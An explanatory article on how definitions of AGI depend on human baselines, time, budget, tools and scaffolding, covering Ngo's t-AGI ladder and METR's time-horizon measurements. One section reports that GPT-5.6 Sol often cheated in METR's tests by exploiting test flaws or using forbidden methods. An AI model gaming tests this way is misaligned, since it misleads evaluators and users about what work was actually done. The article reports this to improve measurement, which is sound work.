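# Defining AGI by Time Allowed, Tool Access and Self-Built Scaffolding

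## What a definition of AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, rather than at a single task such as chess. Companies, researchers and forecasters define it differently, and the differences have begun to matter because prominent people now say that AGI exists. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there". Neither named a definition, a test or a threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Without those, it is hard to say what evidence could prove either claim wrong.

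Much of what definitions of AGI leave out is practical: how long the people in the comparison get, how large a budget the machine has, which tools it may use, and who writes the software around it. Changing one of these can make the same machine fail a test it would otherwise pass.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which is mostly about how molecular manufacturing could upset the military balance. Gubrud used it to mean AI systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation.

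The phrase spread independently of Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a less provocative title than "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He also had doubts about the word "general", since any real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others. Every definition of AGI therefore has to specify how general a system must be.

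The range of tasks AGI is expected to cover has narrowed over time. At first the term covered anything a person could do, including making coffee or fixing a car, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. When robotics fell behind, most of the field limited it to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones.

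### Three short definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard and explicitly defines human-level AI, not economically valuable AI.

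A tie with the humans satisfies DeepMind's definition but not OpenAI's. OpenAI's covers work that somebody would pay for, while DeepMind's covers thinking of any kind. Neither definition specifies which humans to compare against, whether they have an hour or a month, or whether "most" means 51% or 95%. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, similarly objects that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three parameters unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort.

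Aguilera Briones then tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the family that scores task performance. It failed under three others and was undecided under the economic family, for lack of evidence that machines were replacing labour. These results are more useful for showing how much the answer depends on the definition than for any individual verdict, because one person chose the definitions and did the scoring, and the evidence is now old.

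The companies wrote these sentences to state aims, as a charter does, not to serve as test protocols. That is a problem only when someone uses one to announce a result.

### One bug, four set-ups

A small programming job can introduce the vocabulary. Suppose a website's login page lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing from the AI company Anthropic, uses this bug as an example task. A programmer would find the faulty check, correct it, and run a few tests to confirm the fix.

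In the first set-up, someone pastes the code into a language model and asks for a fix. The model is the trained network alone. It reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text often shorter than a word, and developers usually charge by the token. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. The fix may be right, but the model cannot run it to check.

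The second set-up adds a code interpreter, a tool that runs code and returns the result. Web search and database access are also tools. To use a tool, the model outputs a request in a fixed format, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Test results can now show that the model's first fix rejects an empty password but crashes when the browser sends no password at all.

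In the third, software calls the model repeatedly. The model opens files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries something else, until the tests pass or the money runs out. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, the software also keeps a record of earlier attempts and feeds back the relevant parts. The software that supplies the tools, prompts, memory and loop is called the scaffold, though many developers call it the "harness". Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the part that runs the loop, but admits that usage varies. A model and its scaffold together make an agent. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2026) defines an agent in much the same way, as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools.

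In the fourth set-up, after a few such bugs, the model writes a helper program that submits blank, missing and very long entries to every form on the site. It saves the program and runs it whenever a new report comes in. The program is an example of a self-built scaffold, which is any notes, tools or agent code that a model writes and then uses.

The network is identical in all four cases. Its out-of-the-box performance is what it achieves with a minimal, general scaffold and no preparation for the task, which here is roughly a plain version of the third set-up. Improving on that requires elicitation, the work evaluators do to bring out a model's best performance without retraining it from scratch. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques including prompts that break a task into steps, extra tools, a better scaffold, picking the best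 of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved results as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

Testers who skip this work can badly underestimate a model. Testers can also overestimate a model if they adjust prompts on the same questions they later report, because the score then partly reflects the adjusting. To prevent this, *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of governments, tells evaluators to tune on one set of questions and report results on another that they have not looked at.

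### The conditions

A definition that someone could test has to fix nine things.

A definition that compares a machine with humans must first specify which humans: adults at random, well-educated adults, those who do the task for a living, or the best specialists alive. It must also specify how long a person of stated skill needs, or is given, for the task. A lawyer produces a sketch in ten minutes and a finished brief in a week, so how the same machine compares depends on the time the lawyer is given. The definition must also specify which tools the people can use, which today might well include an AI model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that a human baseline should itself be statistically robust, which is rarely possible with a handful of volunteers.

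The machine's budget covers tokens, money, clock time and the number of copies working in parallel. A definition also has to state the machine's tools, its scaffold and who built the scaffold: the developer, the testers, engineers who have studied the tasks, or the model itself. It has to include smaller settings too. In its guidance, the network asks evaluators to report reasoning effort, which is how much working-out a model does before it answers, and warns that the number of attempts affects some scores. It also asks for the name of the company that hosts the model, because the same model can have materially different capabilities on different hosts.

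The remaining things to specify are the set of tasks, the share of them that the machine must pass, and how reliably it must pass them. Reliability is easy to overlook, but it makes a large difference. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three tries, it succeeds every time only about 42% of the time, but at least once about 98% of the time. One success is enough for a mathematician looking for a proof, while a payroll office needs every try to succeed. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges the US standards institute, NIST, to make reliability a test objective separate from capability.

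A hypothetical test illustrates how much each choice affects whether a machine counts as AGI. The machine and a group of professionals attempt the same 100 office tasks. Judges compare the results without knowing who produced them, and the machine matches a professional on a task if they rate its work at least as good. To count as AGI, it must do this on at least 80 tasks. Under the starting conditions it manages 82 and passes. Each row of the table changes one condition and keeps the others the same.

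| Condition | Starting setting | Changed setting | Tasks matched | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Professionals in each field | Adults at random | 95 | Pass |
| Human time | One hour | Eight hours | 58 | Fail |
| People's tools | Web and office software | The same, plus an AI assistant | 41 | Fail |
| Machine budget | $10 a task | $1 a task | 69 | Fail |
| Machine's tools | Web and code interpreter | None | 55 | Fail |
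| Scaffold and its author | Plain loop by the testers | Custom software by engineers who know the tasks | 93 | Pass |
| Set of tasks | 100 desk tasks | 30 of them replaced by live negotiations | 63 | Fail |
| Share to pass | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 82 | Fail |
| Reliability | One attempt | Three successes in a row | 74 | Fail |

To illustrate the last row, suppose the machine always succeeds on 70 tasks, succeeds six times in ten on another 20, and never succeeds on the remaining 10. The same behaviour gives different scores depending on how many successes are required. A single attempt at each task gives 70 + 12 = 82 on average. If three successes in a row are required, the chance of passing each of the 20 middling tasks is 0.6³, or about 0.22, so they contribute only about 4 and the total drops to 74. If one success in three tries is enough, the total rises to about 89.

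Which setting in the table matters depends on who is using the result. An employer cares about the $1 row, while an institute that worries about misuse wants to know what happens with the engineers' scaffold and a generous budget. Agreement on all nine conditions would still not end the argument over AGI. Aguilera Briones thinks the word both describes and appraises, so competent people will keep disagreeing about which achievements deserve it, however much evidence comes in. That seems right, but other people can at least check a claim that states its conditions. Testers are still some way from stating them routinely. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

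### The model and the system

People who argue about AGI often confuse what a model can do with what a system containing it can do. Anthropic says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. A score from the third or fourth set-up above therefore measures the whole system. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles.

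The more a scaffold contributes to a system's score, the less the score reflects the model's own ability. Suppose engineers know that every bug in a test is a login fault, and they write a scaffold that inspects the password code first. The agent passes, but much of the skill came from the engineers. A customer who only wants the bugs fixed may not mind, but the result is weak evidence that the model is generally intelligent.

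*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes a way to tell whether a system's abilities come from the model or its scaffold. Testers run the same tasks with the full scaffold, with a damaged one, and with none. They might damage the scaffold by corrupting or deleting 30% of the entries in the database the system consults, cutting the amount of text it can take in to a fifth, or substituting weaker tools. If scores fall but the pattern of strengths and weaknesses survives, the scaffold was helping abilities the model has, whereas if performance collapses, the scaffold was supplying them. The paper proposes scoring systems under the damaged or minimal conditions as well as with the full scaffold.

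One objection to testing a model without its tools is that accountants also do worse without their spreadsheets. A test that removes every aid may measure the model in a condition in which nobody would use it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants test conditions to resemble real use as far as is practical, and points out that testing a model with a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what it could do with a better one.

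Nobody observes a model on its own. Even the first set-up involves a prompt, a length limit and somebody's servers. "What the model can do" is shorthand for a range, with out-of-the-box performance near the bottom and the best result anyone has elicited so far at the top. The top can rise years after training ends, whenever someone finds a better method of eliciting performance.

Self-built scaffolds make it harder to separate the model from the system around it. The program that tests every form on the website sits outside the neural network, so strictly it is part of the system. But no engineer wrote it, and if the model can produce such a program from scratch whenever it needs one, there is a good case for counting the result as the model's own ability. OpenAI's definition uses the word "systems", so it can include the helper program whoever wrote it. DeepMind's uses only "AI", which could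 mean the model alone or the whole system.

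## Human time as a yardstick

Human time is the condition with the most theory and measurement behind it. In 2023 Richard Ngo, then an AI researcher at OpenAI, proposed building it into the definition of AGI. The nonprofit METR has since measured a related quantity. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which an AI agent has a predicted 50% chance of success. The two approaches are easy to confuse because both rate machines in hours, but a machine that scores 16 hours on METR's measure may fall far short of what Ngo would call a 16-hour AGI.

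### The t-AGI ladder

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Ngo argued that treating AGI as a yes-or-no threshold makes less sense as AGI gets closer, and he proposed a spectrum instead. A t-AGI is a system that does better than most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t per task. Raising t makes the standard harder to meet, and Ngo gave examples for six values of t.

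| Time t | Examples of what the system must do better than most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer trivia questions, recognise objects in images, judge whether a sentence is grammatical, predict what happens when someone pushes a string |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text or video, look up facts, justify an opinion, blur an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Sit exams, write short articles, diagnose patients, give legal opinions, do therapy, learn the rules of a new game |
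| 1 day | Write insightful essays, negotiate business deals, develop new apps, run scientific experiments, review papers |
| 1 month | Found a startup, supervise large projects, write a new operating system, become proficient in a new field, make scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs.

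Ngo chose experts for the comparison because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks that beating them means little. Few people play chess well, and most cannot program at all. The definition limits how long the humans have, but not how long the system runs or how many copies of it are used. Ngo left these out because he expected that a system able to do a task at all would almost always need only a negligible fraction of the world's computing power to do it. A system that takes a week and a large sum of money to do a one-hour task could therefore still count as a 1-hour AGI.

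A second variable, n, extends the scale past individual human ability. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n humans who work together on a task for time t. Ngo added n because he expected that, for any t, the first 100t-AGIs would be far better than any human at tasks of length t, and t alone doesn't show how much better. On this view, the first system to beat most experts at 100-hour projects would do one-hour tasks much better than anyone alive. When Ngo thinks about superintelligence, he typically has in mind a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year.

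### Does length measure difficulty?

The ladder is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines. Ngo offered several reasons to expect this. Staying coherent over a long task is hard even for humans, although evolution presumably selected strongly for it. A language model that works longer drifts further from the kind of text it learned from. Training on long tasks takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers can collect fewer examples.

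Ngo stopped at a year because he thought that people could almost always split much longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, into parts that do not require the full context. If that is right, a system that can do any one-year task can do nearly any longer one by working through the parts.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, challenged the link between time and difficulty in the comments under Ngo's post. He had once helped with the early design of a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and had spent a month or two building up a set of concepts specific to that device. If a colleague then suggested a laser with lower peak power, Byrnes could list the good and bad effects on performance in about a second, even if nobody had raised the question before. That speed would put the task on the bottom rung of the ladder, but it depended on the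 thinking he had already done. He did not think a language model could have given the answer in any amount of time, because no close analogue of the device existed on the internet.

Ngo replied that the task was the month of research, so a machine would need to be a 1-month AGI to do it. He thought it would be unfair to test a machine only on the questions that one expert happened to have been studying, since GPT-4 probably knew plenty about lidar in general that the expert did not. This reply saves the definition, but choosing t does not settle when to start the clock, because every expert arrives with years of untimed preparation. Byrnes proposed specifying that the human begins the task knowing only things that appear several times on the internet.

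Byrnes then made the objection harder to answer by comparing two tasks that might each take a person a month, summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original lidar research. He expected language models to manage the summary soon, if they could not already, but thought the research was "forever beyond" them without new algorithmic breakthroughs. Ngo agreed that machines would not master all one-month tasks at once, but he predicted that they would master them closer together than someone without his framework would expect. Evidence can bear on this central disagreement. If machines master some month-long tasks years before others, then the kind of task matters more than its length, and t is a poor yardstick.

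Another commenter objected to stopping at one year, because becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes far longer. An AI that could do every existing profession but could not learn a new one would still leave work for humans whenever a new profession appeared. Ngo's ladder does include some learning, since its one-month rung covers becoming proficient in a new field. But his idea that long projects split into parts looks weakest for learning, because a hospital cannot produce a surgeon in one year by dividing ten years of training among ten trainees. A machine can skip much of that training if it has already learned from what surgeons have written, but no such writing exists for a profession that does not exist yet.

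### How METR measures a time horizon

METR asks a narrower question than Ngo, one it can answer with data. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes people, at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. It does not measure how long the agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

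The method first appeared in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which used 170 tasks in software engineering and research. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each is self-contained, and software can check whether an attempt succeeded.

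METR tries to exclude work that is long only because it combines many separate short tasks. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR's task suite therefore concentrates on the ability to stay coherent over time, which Ngo expected to be hard for machines.

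METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them on each task, asking them to finish as quickly as they can. They generally have the same instructions and tools as the agents. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* reports that in the original study they earned bonuses for speed or success, and that they failed a task if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or were still working after eight hours.

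METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5, so a single slow worker has less influence. Where no usable times exist, as is the case for most of the longest tasks, METR uses an estimate of how long the task would take an expert. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

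Next, METR puts each model in a scaffold, adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and then runs the resulting agent several times on each task in a separate, larger group. Each attempt either passes or fails.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results, which gives the agent's probability of success on a task that takes a human time t. METR uses a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

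P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This simplifies to 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). When t equals h, the probability is a half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For each agent, METR finds the h and β that make its actual passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result.

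### From 50% to other success rates

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate. Setting the probability to p and solving for t produces the formula:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent has h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, close to METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. Raising 0.25 to the power 1/0.6 gives roughly 0.1, and multiplying by 12 hours gives an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours.

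The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. With the same two parameters, the formula gives about 18 minutes at 90% and about 20 seconds at 99%. But the agent would still have about a one-in-three chance on a task that takes a person a 40-hour week. The slope β therefore matters as much as the headline number. If β were 1, the same 12-hour agent would have an 80% horizon of three hours.

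The 99% figure was calculated, not measured. METR does not publish horizons at that level because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. Agents also sometimes fail easy tasks, and the logistic curve fits those failures poorly.

The 50% figure could mean that an agent always solves half the tasks of a given length, or that it has an even chance on every one. METR found something in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent's failures are predictable, an employer can learn which tasks not to give it, but if they are random, somebody has to check all its work.

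### How fast horizons have grown

METR's estimates have risen from minutes to more than a working day in about three years.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
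| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The first five rows come from the January 2026 release, before a correction that lowered recent models' horizons somewhat. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), where Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said she did not take the specific number literally.

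From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days, or a little over six months, which METR rounds to seven. Growth has been faster recently. With the enlarged suite, the doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The original suite gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. The two sets of estimates do not cover exactly the same models, but METR attributes the difference mainly to the choice of tasks.

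In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve shallower than the data warranted. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

Choices that aren't mistakes can have similar effects. When METR's analyst altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, and without them it fell more steeply and reached 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks whose content is public lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a handful of machine-learning problems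 on which the model did very well.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its human testers are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A definition of AGI that required "a 16-hour horizon" would therefore rest on a less reliable measurement than the growth rate.

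Human time is also an uneven scale. METR's curve assumes that every tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for machines rises with human time. It hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

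Some of the rapid progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably came from crossing this flat stretch. Later models' gains are more impressive because they came on the steeper part, where difficulty rises faster with length. The result only partly supports Ngo's premise. Length tracks difficulty for software tasks above half an hour, but among the shortest tasks an extra 20 minutes adds little difficulty.

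### Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025

These measurements allow a partial check on Ngo's 2023 predictions. He published a list of things he thought neural networks would more likely than not be able to do by the end of 2025, along with some at which he expected the best humans to still be ahead.

One prediction was that AI would design, code and distribute whole apps by itself, except the most complex ones. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in METR's January 2026 comparison, had a five-hour time horizon, which suggests the prediction was about right on design and coding. METR's tasks provide less evidence about distribution, which involves app stores, accounts and customers.

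Ngo also predicted that AI would beat any human on any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in 10 minutes. Taken literally, this was too optimistic. Opus 4.6, released in 2026, still failed some of METR's tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. Beating "any" human on "any" task is a much higher bar than Ngo's own definition of a t-AGI, which only has to beat most experts on most tasks.

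He was right that the best humans would still be better at robustly pursuing a plan over several days, at least if the software results are a guide. At the end of 2025, the longest horizon in METR's table was under one working day, even at a 50% chance of success.

In the comments, Ngo also made what he called a "very haphazard" guess that t would grow tenfold every year and a half. That equals a doubling about every 165 days, the rate METR found with its original suite for models since 2023. The match is partly luck, since Ngo was guessing about most cognitive tasks and METR measured software. With its enlarged suite, METR found faster progress in software than Ngo had guessed.

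### Beyond 16 hours

A test can locate an agent's 50% point only if the agent fails a reasonable number of tasks. By early 2026 the best models were failing too few. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and the human times for most of the long ones are estimates. An "at least 16 hours" result therefore shows that a model is beyond the range the test can measure reliably, but not how far beyond.

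The problem was worse by June, when METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to establish quickly what the model could not do. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR did notice weaknesses that a pass mark might hide. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

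METR published a new measurement on 20 November 2026, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information. The length of task that leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

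That rate is within the range METR had found for recent years, so growth does not seem to have slowed. It is less clear how comparable the new figure is with the old ones. When METR replaced 170 tasks with 228 similar ones, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one version of GPT-4's fell by 57%. A suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks could plausibly change the estimates more.

### One model, three horizons

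A model's horizon can depend heavily on the scoring rule, as METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. The model often cheated during testing, either by exploiting a flaw in the test or by using a method that the task ruled out. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and it had to decide how to score those attempts.

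| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At a doubling time of 131 days, that gap equals about twenty months of progress.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for an employer, because a program that passes its tests through a loophole is still broken. But the rule can underestimate a model's ability, since the model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success has the opposite problem, because it credits the model with work it didn't do.

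Leaving the attempts out works only if the discarded tasks resemble the others, and here they did not. Dropping them left no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, which is why the upper end of the interval exceeds five working years. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Based on the general trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, it judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

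A better remedy would be to prevent the cheating. METR thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so clearer rules might give a more useful result than any rescoring afterwards. The task descriptions in a definition of AGI therefore have to state what counts as a legitimate solution, because otherwise two testers could agree on the people, time, budget and tools and still disagree by a factor of 24.

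### Why a 16-hour horizon is not a 16-hour AGI

A 16-hour AGI in Ngo's sense would beat most experts on most cognitive tasks when each expert has two working days. This is a much stronger claim than a 16-hour horizon supports.

The most obvious difference is the subject matter. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Programming may suit machines better than most work, because it has many problems whose answers a computer can check, and developers can train models on these by trial and error. A lawyer or a manager often has to wait months to learn whether a decision was good.

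The people in METR's comparison also lack context. The tasks come with everything a newcomer needs, which is fair to both humans and machines but unlike most jobs. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would be quicker, so an experienced employee might finish a 16-hour task in an afternoon. A machine that matched the contractor would therefore not have matched the employee. Byrnes's lidar problem applies here too, because the employee's speed comes from months of learning that the measured time excludes.

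METR's tasks also have clear success criteria that a program checks, whereas much real work involves other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when reviewers judged the work as a whole.

The November update tested this more directly, with tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The gap between these tasks and week-long programming jobs gives Byrnes some support, since the kind of work a person does in the time seems to matter a great deal. His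 "forever" looks much harder to defend, given how quickly scores on the judgment tasks are improving.

Data from inside AI companies also suggest that models have shorter time horizons on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the difference at an 80% success rate. The horizons he extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data for comparable models, and 41 times those in Google's. For the leading models in September, he estimated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which works out to about 12 minutes.

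These ratios are rough. METR had no reliable measurements at that level, so Naam converted scores from a general capabilities index into METR-style hours, and any error in that conversion also affects the ratios. Tasks inside a company may also fail for reasons that have little to do with the model, such as a vague or impossible request, and these failures still count against it. But even if Naam's ratio is ten times too high, the internal horizon would still be only about a third of the benchmark horizon.

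In a separate test by the research group Epoch AI, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch's staff. The six included the two models in the title, which then topped Epoch's capabilities index. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The remaining difference is between succeeding half the time and beating most experts. These standards are on different scales, so 50% is not always the lower one. Suppose five experts try a task. Three succeed, in one, two and four hours, and the other two give up. METR would use only the successful times, whose geometric mean is two hours. If all five experts had been stopped after two hours, only two would have finished, so an agent with a 50% chance of success would succeed more often than they did. On a routine task that all five could finish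 in just under two hours, the same agent would do worse than every expert. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed human attempts into account raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR's usual method may sometimes understate models' abilities.

A pass also doesn't show that the machine did better than a human expert. If both produce working code, METR's scoring treats them alike, even if one program is much better. Ngo's definition requires a comparison of quality. To test whether a system is a 16-hour AGI, someone would have to give experts in many fields 16 hours per task, give the system the same tasks, and have judges compare the results blind. That would be expensive, because ten experts on each of 100 tasks would need 16,000 hours of skilled work, or about eight working years, not counting the expense of paying the judges and running the machine.

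## How much the machine may spend

If a test gives each expert 16 hours, its designers also have to decide what to give the machine. "The same 16 hours" is ambiguous because a machine can use tokens, money, clock time and parallel copies of itself, and Ngo's definition of a t-AGI limits none of them.

### Four kinds of budget

The machine gets far more done than a person in the same number of hours, so clock time is harder to match fairly than it looks. METR explains that this is partly because the machine often writes code in one go and needs to look up fewer things. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) points out that an agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. Speed also depends on the company that hosts the model, so the same agent might meet a deadline on one company's servers and miss it on another's.

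Running copies in parallel multiplies the work done in a given clock time. Eight copies running for two hours and one copy running for 16 both use 16 machine-hours. The single copy can build on everything it has learned, whereas the eight can't learn from one another unless the scaffold lets them communicate.

Tokens track computing work more directly, but people don't use them, so a fair allowance needs a rate for converting human time into tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a rough one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares human times with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. The tokens rise roughly in proportion to human time. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. Those round figures rise faster than proportionally,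 so they are only a loose guide.

Money is the most direct way to compare people and machines, because both cost dollars. METR (2026), in a July note on ways to measure ability, calls equal spending on humans and agents "a natural choice for interpretability". At $150 an hour, a wage METR uses for a junior AI researcher, 16 hours of human work would correspond to $2,400 of computing for the machine. METR adds that the total should include every cost, such as that of running an experiment.

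A budget in any unit sets only a maximum, and agents often use much less. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, both agents left more than half of their money for model use unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. In one run, the agent had ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and then never changed course, although it had 110 hours left. A person would probably have used that time, so giving a person and an agent the same budget doesn't guarantee that they will put in the same effort.

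### RE-Bench and the crossing curves

The time limit can determine whether AI systems or human experts score higher on a test. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, reports results from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR released in 2024. The best AI systems of the time scored four times as high as human experts with two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the AI systems with 32 hours.

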